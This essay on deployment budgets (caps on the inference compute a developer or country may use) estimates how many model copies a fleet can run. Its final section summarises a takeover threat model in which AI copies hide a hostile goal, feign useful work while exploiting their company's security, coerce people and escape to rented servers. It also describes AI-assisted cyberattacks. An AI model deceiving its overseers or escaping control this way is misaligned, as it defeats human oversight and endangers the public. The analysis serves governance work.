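# Limits on the total inference compute a developer or a country may run

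## What is a deployment budget, and what would it limit?

A deployment budget is a cap on the total computing that an AI developer, or a whole country, may use to run AI models. Most existing rules about AI and computing apply instead to the computing used to create a model. But a finished model can run as one copy or as ten million. A deployment budget is meant to limit the number of copies and, through it, the total mental work they do. No government appears to have adopted such a budget. The idea is found mostly within wider proposals for slowing or controlling AI, some of which only imply it.

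### Training, inference and copies

A developer trains a model by using chips to process a very large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs become useful. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips must do arithmetic for every token.

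That arithmetic uses two units with similar names. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the count to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Training compute is normally given as a count, because a training run ends. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so one can state its compute either as a rate or as a count over some period.

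Both kinds of work run mostly on specialised AI chips in data centres. Fleets mix makes and generations of chip, so analysts usually convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) treats sixteen of Nvidia's older A100 chips as roughly equal to five H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

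A model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to duplicate, but running the model takes chips. Each answer needs far less computing than the training run did, but the answers add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that inference already took up most AI computing, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that it made up 90% of the company's workload. The chips that trained a model can also run a great many copies of it on the day training ends. A "copy" here means one running instance working on its own stream of tasks, even if it shares a chip with others, as it often does. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites an estimate of "millions" of copies by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

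### What a training cap leaves open

Suppose a country forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Two developers each train a model at that limit, and the models are equally good. One copy of either model, working at a normal pace, needs 10^13 FLOP/s (a round number for illustration).

The smaller developer runs 1,000 copies, which takes 10^16 FLOP/s, or ten H100s at full speed. Over a year, that is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some 3% of the compute used in the training run. The larger developer runs ten million copies, which takes 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100s. Over a year, that is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three hundred times the compute used in the training run. (Real chips never reach full speed, so both developers would need more of them, but the ratio stays the same.) Both developers comply with the training cap, which does not distinguish between them. A deployment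 budget of 10^18 FLOP/s would not affect the smaller developer but would limit the larger one to 100,000 copies.

A cap on compute per query or per task differs from a deployment budget and in one respect works against it. Models can often give better answers by reasoning longer or making several attempts, and a per-task cap limits this extra compute. If *I* is the total rate of inference in FLOP/s and *c* is the compute each task uses, a developer completes *I*/*c* tasks per second. A per-task cap limits *c* but not *I*, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can respond by doing more tasks. Forethought's essay describes the reverse case, in which each task needs a hundred times more inference and the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Under a deployment budget, the developer can still choose between running many quick copies and running fewer slow, careful ones.

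A developer can use inference compute to run more copies of a model or to give each copy more tokens per task. How much this choice matters depends on how far extra tokens keep improving performance. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Ord, finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Beyond that point, a developer can do little with spare inference compute except run more copies.

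Finally, limits on chips owned, such as export quotas, restrict capacity, whereas a deployment budget restricts use. A company may own chips that sit idle or are used only for training, or it may own none and rent all the chips it uses. Barnett uses the term "FLOP cap" for a limit on the operations an actor may use in a period, say 10^21 per month, with the allowance renewed on a schedule or after an audit. A "hardware cap" limits the chips an actor may own and use, say 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is about five H100s.

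The two examples are separate illustrations, so their limits do not match. Five H100s running at full speed for thirty days would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, thirteen times the monthly allowance. An actor can therefore own much more computing capacity than a budget would let it use. Barnett was asking whether such caps on research would slow the invention of better training methods, so neither cap applies specifically to inference. But a FLOP cap restricted to inference is a deployment budget.

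### The choices a budget has to settle

"Total inference" is underspecified until someone picks a unit, decides whose inference to add up and decides which uses go into the sum.

| Choice | Option | What it holds down | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | FLOP per year | Total computing over the year | Allows a short burst with very many copies |
| | FLOP/s | Computing at any one moment, and so the number of simultaneous copies | Unused allowance at quiet hours is lost; needs continuous measurement |
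| | Chip-hours in H100-equivalents | Time on hardware | Depends on the conversion ratios; a half-busy chip costs as much as a busy one |
| | Tokens | Text read and written | A token from a large model costs more, and may be worth more, than one from a small model |
| | Copies | Instances running in parallel | A fast copy counts the same as a slow one |
| Who | One AI system | The reach of a single system | The developer can run several systems side by side |
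| | The developer | All of a company's models together | Subsidiaries, licensees and rented chips |
| | The cloud provider | Everything on the provider's chips | Customers can spread work over several providers |
| | The state | All inference within a country | Leaves open who gets which share; companies can run models abroad |
| Uses | Serving customers only | Public and commercial use | Misses copies that work inside the developer |
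| | All inference, internal and external | Every copy | Needs a line between inference and training |
| | All inference except exempt uses, such as safety monitoring | Every copy outside the exemptions | Rewards relabelling |

A yearly compute allowance limits total work but does little to limit how many copies run at once. At the assumed 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, an allowance of about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP would keep 10,000 copies running for a year, 120,000 for a month, or 3.65 million for a single day. A yearly allowance is the natural measure if the aim is to limit the work done over a year, since bursts then hardly matter. To prevent a sudden mass of copies from all working on one project, the rule needs a rate limit or a short accounting period.

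Choosing whom to cap is difficult because developers can split their work to get around a limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer can break a forbidden training run into sub-tasks, each small enough for a permitted cluster of chips. They conclude that regulators should use limits on clusters only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute over time. Inference is even easier to split than training, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data. A cap on each system or data centre would therefore do little unless someone also added up each company's total.

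The most important choice may be which uses of compute a budget counts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a form on which AI companies would disclose how they divide their compute, measured in GPU-hours (hours of use of an AI chip). In their hypothetical example, serving customers (external inference) takes 19% of a company's compute, classifiers that watch for misuse take 4%, and research to make models more capable takes 64%. Internal inference includes the company's own coding agents, its evaluations of models, and the trial runs from which a model learns during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities research when it helps build better models. A budget that covered only service to customers would therefore apply to about a fifth of this company's compute and exclude every copy of a model working on the next one.

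Their own plan would increase external inference, raising the share of compute that serves customers to 51% and cutting the share that goes to capabilities from about two-thirds to 20%. This limits one use of compute, so a company could comply while running more copies of its models in total than before.

### One allowance or two

An inference budget can be separate from the training budget or combined with it. Under a combined budget, a developer has one total for both activities, so compute used for one leaves less for the other. Under separate budgets, a developer can't use leftover training compute for inference.

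If a developer with a pooled allowance of 10^26 FLOP per year uses 9 × 10^25 on training, it has 10^25 left, enough to run about 32,000 copies all year on the earlier assumption. If it trains nothing, it can run about 320,000. If the same total is instead divided into separate limits of 9 × 10^25 for training and 10^25 for inference, the developer can run about 32,000 copies whether or not it trains a model.

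A separate allowance for deployment is clearly better for limiting copies than a pool shared with training. A pool has to be large enough for whatever training the regulator means to permit, and a developer that skips a training run can use the whole pool to run copies. If the regulator also wants to slow the development of new models, the pool has the advantage of giving developers a reason to train less, because every training run leaves less compute for deployment.

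A single ceiling on training and inference combined also has a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide where one stops and the other starts. That boundary is badly blurred. When a developer runs a model to write synthetic data and then trains a new model on that data, the first step is technically inference, but its purpose is training. With two ceilings, a developer will count such work under whichever has room. A separate inference allowance therefore needs a rule that says where this work counts, preferably under only one ceiling.

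Some of the literature seems to favour pooling training and inference compute, but it concerns how to rate a model, which is a different problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any compute measure of a model's performance should include inference, since developers can trade it against training to reach the same result. Forethought's essay raises a serious objection to building such a combined figure into the legal threshold for dangerous models, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on what it is. The objection has much less force against an allowance, which meters how much compute a company or state uses and doesn't require anyone to label a model dangerous.

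### What the law limits now

The compute thresholds now in law apply to training. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Exceeding this threshold is legal, but the provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also defines the models it covers by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

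In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Sastry and colleagues, the order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking. This requirement came closer to covering inference, because such a cluster can serve customers as well as train models, but it did not limit how much hardware a company could own or run.

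Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the European and American rules with the UK's emerging, non-statutory code and found that none of them places an obligation on inference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out a partial exception: the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation as training compute. Some inference therefore counts towards the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, provided it happens before release and serves to improve the model, but inference for customers does not. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks regulators would have to stretch the Act's phrase about compute used for training "quite far" to cover models that gain their abilities by reasoning at length when in use.

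No current law or international agreement appears to cap the total inference of a company or a country. Proposals go a little further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements or for verifying them, and found that four set numerical thresholds. All four would prohibit training above a total of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, depending on the plan. Only two also strictly limit processing speed. One is Anthony Aguirre's, which would limit a system to 10^20 FLOP/s.

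Even plans to nearly halt AI development can leave the amount of inference unlimited. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a threshold and move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, but would permit inference on existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous models did exist, the paper would have inspectors look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. These checks would restrict which models run and what they do, but an approved model doing permitted work could still run in as many copies as the monitored chips allow.

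## How many copies can a given amount of compute run?

A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents can run roughly 100,000 copies of a leading open-weight model of late 2026, if each copy generates 50 tokens per second continuously. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The size of an open-weight model is public, so most of the uncertainty comes from how efficiently the chips run and how much input text each copy processes.

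### Operations per token

A language model needs about 2*P* operations to process one token, where *P* is the number of parameters (weights) it uses, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of the blocks. For these models, *P* counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a single token. The estimate leaves out some of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text.

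Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, is a good example. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome. One token therefore takes about 2.1 × 10^11 operations. An H100 running at its full 10^15 FLOP/s could process 4,800 tokens per second, enough for 96 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Each copy would use about 10^13 FLOP/s, the round figure used in the earlier example of two developers under a training cap.

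### Memory and batching

Real chips run far fewer than 96 copies, mainly because of memory. A chip has to fetch the weights from its memory every time it uses them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing appendix to the scenario *AI 2027*, lists an H100 as having about 90 GB of fast memory and a reading speed, or bandwidth, of 3.6 TB per second. At four bits each, K3.1 Pro's active parameters take up 52 GB, which an H100 can read about 69 times per second. Even if the whole model fitted on one chip, an H100 running a single copy would produce at most 69 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units would sit idle more than 98% of the time.

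Serving software gets around this by batching, which means reading the weights once to compute the next token for many copies. Batching helps less with a mixture of experts, because different copies use different experts, and the software has to read nearly all 2.8 trillion parameters for a large batch.

Those parameters also have to fit in the chips' memory. At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 TB, which would fill sixteen H100s almost completely. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the widely used serving program vLLM, gives similar figures for K3, the same-size model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro. K3 barely fits on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200s. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

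The rest of the memory holds each copy's cache, which stores intermediate results for text the copy has already processed. According to K3's published dimensions, 24 of its 93 layers store about 500 numbers for every token, and the other 69 store a fixed amount however long the text gets. At two bytes per number, a copy with 100,000 tokens of text needs about 3 GB of cache. A group of 64 H100s has 5.8 TB of memory, enough for the weights and the caches of about 1,450 such copies, or 23 per chip.

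Filling the memory slows every copy down. An H100 takes 25 milliseconds to read all 90 GB, and it has to do this for each new round of tokens, so no copy can get more than 40 tokens per second. Twenty-three copies at that speed make 920 tokens per second per chip, about a fifth of what the arithmetic would allow, before any losses in communication between chips. (Speculative decoding relaxes the limit on speed. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. On sixteen GB300 chips, vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user without it and 370 with it.)

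### What chips achieve in practice

Measurements suggest that well-run chips achieve about a tenth of their rated speed. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, generated 255 tokens per second in total and 75 per user, which is equivalent to 3.4 copies per chip. The test had about 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so the chip processed about 2,300 tokens per second in all. The model has 49 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* (2026), so a B200 running at its rated 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s could process at most 25,500 tokens per second. The chip achieved 9% of that, close to the 10% that Dean assumes for serving customers.

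Simpler set-ups do much worse. The cloud company Lambda ran 32 simultaneous requests to K3 on sixteen B200s and got nine tokens per second per request, which works out at less than 1% of the chips' rated speed.

Agents, which do long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, complicate the count. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of real coding sessions, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. The chips usually don't have to process all that input afresh, because each turn begins by repeating the previous one and the serving software can reuse the cache. Without this reuse, agents would need far more compute. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, built a hardware benchmark around such sessions. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports that one GB300 handled 57.5 simultaneous agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro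 at 20 tokens per second. That is far more than 3.4 copies, probably because of the slower pace, the heavy reuse and the newer chip system, and perhaps because agents spend time waiting for their tools.

### A worked example

The number of copies, *N*, is

*N* = *F* × *u* / (2*P* × *r* × *s*)

where *F* is the fleet's rated speed, *u* the fraction of it that the chips achieve, *r* the number of tokens processed for each token written, and *s* the number of tokens that each copy writes per second.

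For 100,000 H100-equivalents, *F* is 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10% of that, the chips perform 10^19 useful operations per second, enough for K3.1 Pro to process 4.8 × 10^7 tokens per second. If the copies read eight new tokens for each one they write, as in the DeepSeek test, *r* is 9 and together they write 5.3 million tokens per second. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the chips can run about 107,000 copies, or roughly one per H100-equivalent.

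Scaling the agent benchmark to the same model and fleet gives about 1.1 million agents at 20 tokens per second (counting a GB300 as 2.5 H100s). The number of copies therefore depends heavily on whether a "copy" generates text continuously or is an agent in the middle of a job.

Converting copies into human working hours requires an estimate of how fast a person thinks. Dean treats 500 words per second as 50 times the speed of human thought, which implies about ten words per second for a person. If one word counts as one token, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second is five times as fast as a person. It also runs 168 hours a week, while a person works 40. Each copy is then equivalent to 21 full-time workers, and the fleet to 2.2 million, who would work about 90 million hours a week.

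This last step is by far the weakest. It assumes that there is always work to do and that a token from the model achieves as much as a token of human thought. If the model can't do a task at all, the extra hours achieve nothing.

Even the human speed is debatable. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei counts a model that writes a page in about 20 seconds as 10 to 100 times faster than a person. If a page has 500 words, that model writes 25 words per second, which is only 2.5 times human speed by Dean's measure. Using Amodei's measure instead would raise the estimate for the same machines from 2.2 million workers to roughly 9 to 90 million.

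The following table changes one assumption at a time by a factor of ten.

| Assumption | Base value | Changed to | Copies | Full-time workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None changed | | | 107,000 | 2.2 million |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 10% | 1% | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| | | 100% (out of reach in practice) | 1.1 million | 22 million |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 10.4 billion | 1.1 million | 22 million |
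| | | 1.04 trillion | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| Tokens processed per token written | 9 | 90 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| | | 1 (no reading at all) | 960,000 | 20 million |
| Tokens written per second by each copy | 50 | 5 | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
| | | 500 | 11,000 | 2.2 million |
| Tokens that equal an hour of human work | 36,000 | 3,600 | 107,000 | 22 million |
| | | 360,000 | 107,000 | 220,000 |

Errors in the assumptions behind the copy count multiply. If two assumptions are each wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the fleet runs about 1,000 copies or about ten million. Memory would limit a model of this size to 23 copies per chip, or 2.3 million in total, which rules out ten million, but a smaller model or shorter texts would raise that limit.

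Running each copy faster reduces a chip's total output, which the table doesn't account for. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives the total number of tokens, read and written, that one chip handled at different speeds. At 30 tokens per second per user, a B300 handled 7,855 tokens per second, and at 200 it handled 2,027. If the mix of reading and writing stayed the same, making each copy about seven times faster cut the number of copies by a factor of 26. An operator therefore gets more total work from many slow copies than from a few fast ones.

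H100-equivalents are also a poor guide to copies when a fleet mixes different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the unit by a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second, which leaves out memory, networking and software. These can make a huge difference for a model as large as K3. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 processed 112 times as many tokens per second as an H200 at one speed and 43 times as many at a higher one, though the H200 figure is the same at every speed and so may rest on very few measurements. The GB300's rating is only about two and a half times that of the H200, which has the same rating as an H100. Even chips of the same generation with similar ratings can differ. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026), AMD's MI355X processed 1,622 tokens per second and a B200 processed 3,976, both at 50 tokens per second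 per user. The worked example uses a measurement from a B200, so it describes 40,000 B200s much better than 100,000 actual H100s.

### Why a training fleet can run so many copies

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*PD* operations, and the same amount of compute can later process about 3*D* tokens with the finished model, whatever the model's size.

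*D* is very large. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2, a predecessor of K3 with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. A person reading ten tokens per second would need about 49,000 years to read them. If, for illustration, the main training run took 90 days, the same chips, working just as efficiently, could process about six million tokens per second with the finished model, or 120,000 streams at 50 tokens per second.

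But running a model uses chips less efficiently than training it. If the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed in training but only 10% when running the model, and process nine tokens for each one written, the 120,000 streams shrink to about 3,300 copies. That is still a lot of copies, given that the training run would have needed fewer than 1,000 H100s. The large developers also own or rent far more chips than any past training run needed. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

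### The published estimates

The largest well-known figure comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. His inputs came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much compute future AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can do would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

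Karnofsky's division is correct, but the ratio between his two inputs is far from any seen so far. The same calculation for K2, at 50 tokens per second, gives about 30,000 copies for a year, a ten-thousandth of his figure. To match his ratio with K2's methods, a developer would have to train a model on about ten thousand times as much text, or do an equivalent amount of other training. Using the estimate's 10^30 FLOP in a year would also take 32 million H100s at full speed, more than all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. The estimate is best read as a conditional forecast for the mid-2030s.

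Amodei (2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He links this estimate to the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027 but doesn't show a calculation. He repeats both figures in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) dates to January 2026. At about one copy per H100-equivalent, a leading developer could plausibly run millions of copies of a model the size of K3.1 Pro if it used its whole fleet. But Amodei is describing a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and nobody knows how large such a model would be.

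Dean's April 2025 forecast sets out the steps most explicitly. Dean assumes that the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. In the first quarter of 2027, that share is 400,000 H100-equivalents, which run 300,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens per second each. By the fourth quarter, it is a million H100-equivalents, which run 600,000 copies of a two-trillion-parameter model at 430 tokens per second each. Dean also calculates the extremes for a set of 1,000 specialised inference chips that Dean expects to exist by then, which could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

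| Estimate | Date | Copies | Speed | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | 2022, about roughly 2036 | About 300 million for a year | Roughly human | 10^30 FLOP, as much as training took |
| Amodei | 2024, about roughly 2027 | Millions | 10 to 100 times human | The chips that trained the model |
| Dean | 2025, about early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens per second | 400,000 H100-equivalents |
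| Dean | 2025, about late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens per second | 1 million H100-equivalents |

Dean's numbers for early 2027 look too high. At two operations per parameter, 300,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens per second need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but 400,000 H100-equivalents supply only 4 × 10^20. Chips built for 4-bit arithmetic are about four times as fast, but they would still have to run at 86% of their peak, far above any measured rate. Dean calculated the number of copies from memory bandwidth and did not check whether the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough. The problem largely disappears by late 2027, when Dean expects the model to be a fifth of the size. The hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later count of chips sold was about 20 million.

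### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

All these estimates assume that a copy reaches its full ability with a fixed amount of compute per unit of work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that this fails if a new model gets its ability from long reasoning. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips run 1% as many copies, or the same number at 1% of the speed. Ord treats the two as roughly equivalent because both cut the human-days of work done per day by the same factor. In the worked example, 2.2 million full-time workers become 22,000.

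If so, the first human-level systems would have a much smaller immediate effect than Karnofsky's or Amodei's numbers suggest. Ord thinks they might even cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them before they spread.

A factor of 100 overstates the difference in copies between a long-reasoning model and one that reaches the same ability through more training. Ord cites research in which 10 times more inference improved performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. At that rate, 100 times more inference matches 10 to 100 times more training. Developers commonly increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so the better-trained model would have 3 to 10 times as many parameters and use 3 to 10 times as much compute per token. It could then run in about 10 to 30 times as many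 copies as the long-reasoning model.

The reduction may not last either. A developer can use the results of long reasoning to train a new model, a possibility Ord discusses. If the new model reaches the same answers with less reasoning, the same compute can run more copies again.

### How much compute the developers have

Only OpenAI has disclosed its data centre capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI used such disclosures, financial reports and studies of individual data centres to estimate the chip fleets of five American developers in December 2025. The estimates include all the chips that each developer owned or rented for research, training and inference.

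| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for other things, such as recommending videos or renting capacity to customers.

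The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at 12 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending on how long new chips take to go into service, with 16 million as the reference case. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total, and the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that aren't language models. A budget covering only the five would therefore probably have excluded most of the world's AI chips.

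OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025. Half of its fleet could run roughly 900,000 copies of K3.1 Pro under the worked example's assumptions. The research half also ran models, for instance to produce training data, and the total leaves out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers, which might add 25%. The uncertainty about OpenAI's fleet is around 30% either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about copies per chip. A regulator could therefore set a budget in H100-equivalents with some confidence and still not know within a factor of ten how many copies it was allowing.

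These fleets have grown since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course to quadruple their capacity over the year. If OpenAI does so, it will end 2026 with about seven million H100-equivalents.

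## Why could many copies of a limited model be dangerous?

With seven million H100-equivalents, OpenAI could run several million copies of a model like K3.1 Pro. Even if no copy can do anything a competent person couldn't, a million copies can attack far more companies than ten can, and they can do the work of a million officials for a ruler whose officials might have refused. Some other dangers don't grow with the number of copies. If a weapon depends on a discovery that is beyond the model, running a million copies won't produce that discovery.

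### Outnumbering people

Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being far more intelligent than any person. Other arguments that AI could overpower humanity often assume that level of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as inventing advanced weapons or outplanning every human opponent.

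The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate, each able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, would amount to more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money by trading or developing new technology, use it to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks they could quickly number in the billions and have an economy at least as large as the human one. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Such people would be a threat even if they were no cleverer than anyone on Earth.

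The argument depends on the copies sharing a goal hostile to humanity and working toward it together. Karnofsky asks readers to grant this, and discusses in other posts why an AI might form such a goal. He says little about how the copies would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could email each other.

The copies would also need money, servers and human helpers that nobody could take away, since people could otherwise switch the servers off. Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have a safe base. They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or they might exploit security holes at the company that runs them, so that the company sees them doing useful work while they do something else. He thinks a relatively modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs.

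This last claim looks doubtful at present. One H100-equivalent runs about one copy of K3.1 Pro, so a million hidden copies would need more than half the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which would be very hard to conceal. A few thousand copies would be much easier to hide, but a few thousand people of ordinary ability don't normally overpower even one state. The greater worry is that copies might misuse the servers they already run on, because they would need no new chips.

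The number of copies is less far-fetched. At the rate in the earlier worked example, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025 could have matched the hours of about 350 million people, or 7% of the working-age population. That is within Karnofsky's range, although the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But many rival companies control those chips, and K3.1 Pro can't do everything a remote worker can. Running more copies doesn't add an ability that every copy lacks.

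Rivalry between companies would help only if each company's AI stayed on its owner's side. Karnofsky responds to the "balance of power" objection by arguing that if AIs prefer to cooperate with each other, the danger depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. It is at least plausible that copies of one model would cooperate, since they have identical weights and probably share whatever goals training gave them. Cooperation between models from different developers is a much stronger assumption.

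A deployment budget would limit both the starting population and its growth, because under the cap, copies couldn't spend the money they earned on running more copies. But another scenario in the Cold Takes post counts against relying on a budget alone. In it, people run human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's chips, a situation Karnofsky describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more computing power. To outsiders, this might look like an investment firm renting servers.

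A budget that restricts the use of chips but leaves them in place would create spare capacity that an escaped AI could use. The AI wouldn't keep to the budget, so the number of chips it could reach would matter more than the number of copies its developer was allowed to run.

### Ordinary attacks in large numbers

Cyberattacks provide better evidence, because attackers are already using AI at scale. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed to test an organisation's defences (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools worked faster than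 human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers.

The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had given a similar explanation earlier that month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne blamed the growing risk on the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses. He didn't think AI had created new ways to attack.

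An AI-assisted attack can take little skill. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an intrusion at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a common programming mistake that lets outsiders send commands to a database. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many attackers use older models with weak safeguards and start a new session if one doesn't work.

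More copies help an attacker both by trying the same target repeatedly and by trying more targets. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred attempts and 99% with five hundred. Repeated attempts help only if failure is partly a matter of luck. If the target has no weakness that the model can find, each attempt has no chance of success and more attempts achieve nothing.

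An attacker can also use more copies to try more targets, which doesn't depend on luck in the same way. A copy that spends 90 minutes on each target can attack 16 a day, so 1,000 copies can attack 16,000. If, for illustration, 2% of those targets have a weakness the model can exploit, the attacker would break into 320 organisations a day until the weak ones run out or repair their systems.

The best reply is that defenders can repair the vulnerabilities. The NCSC said that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier. Defenders can run copies too. According to Horne, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

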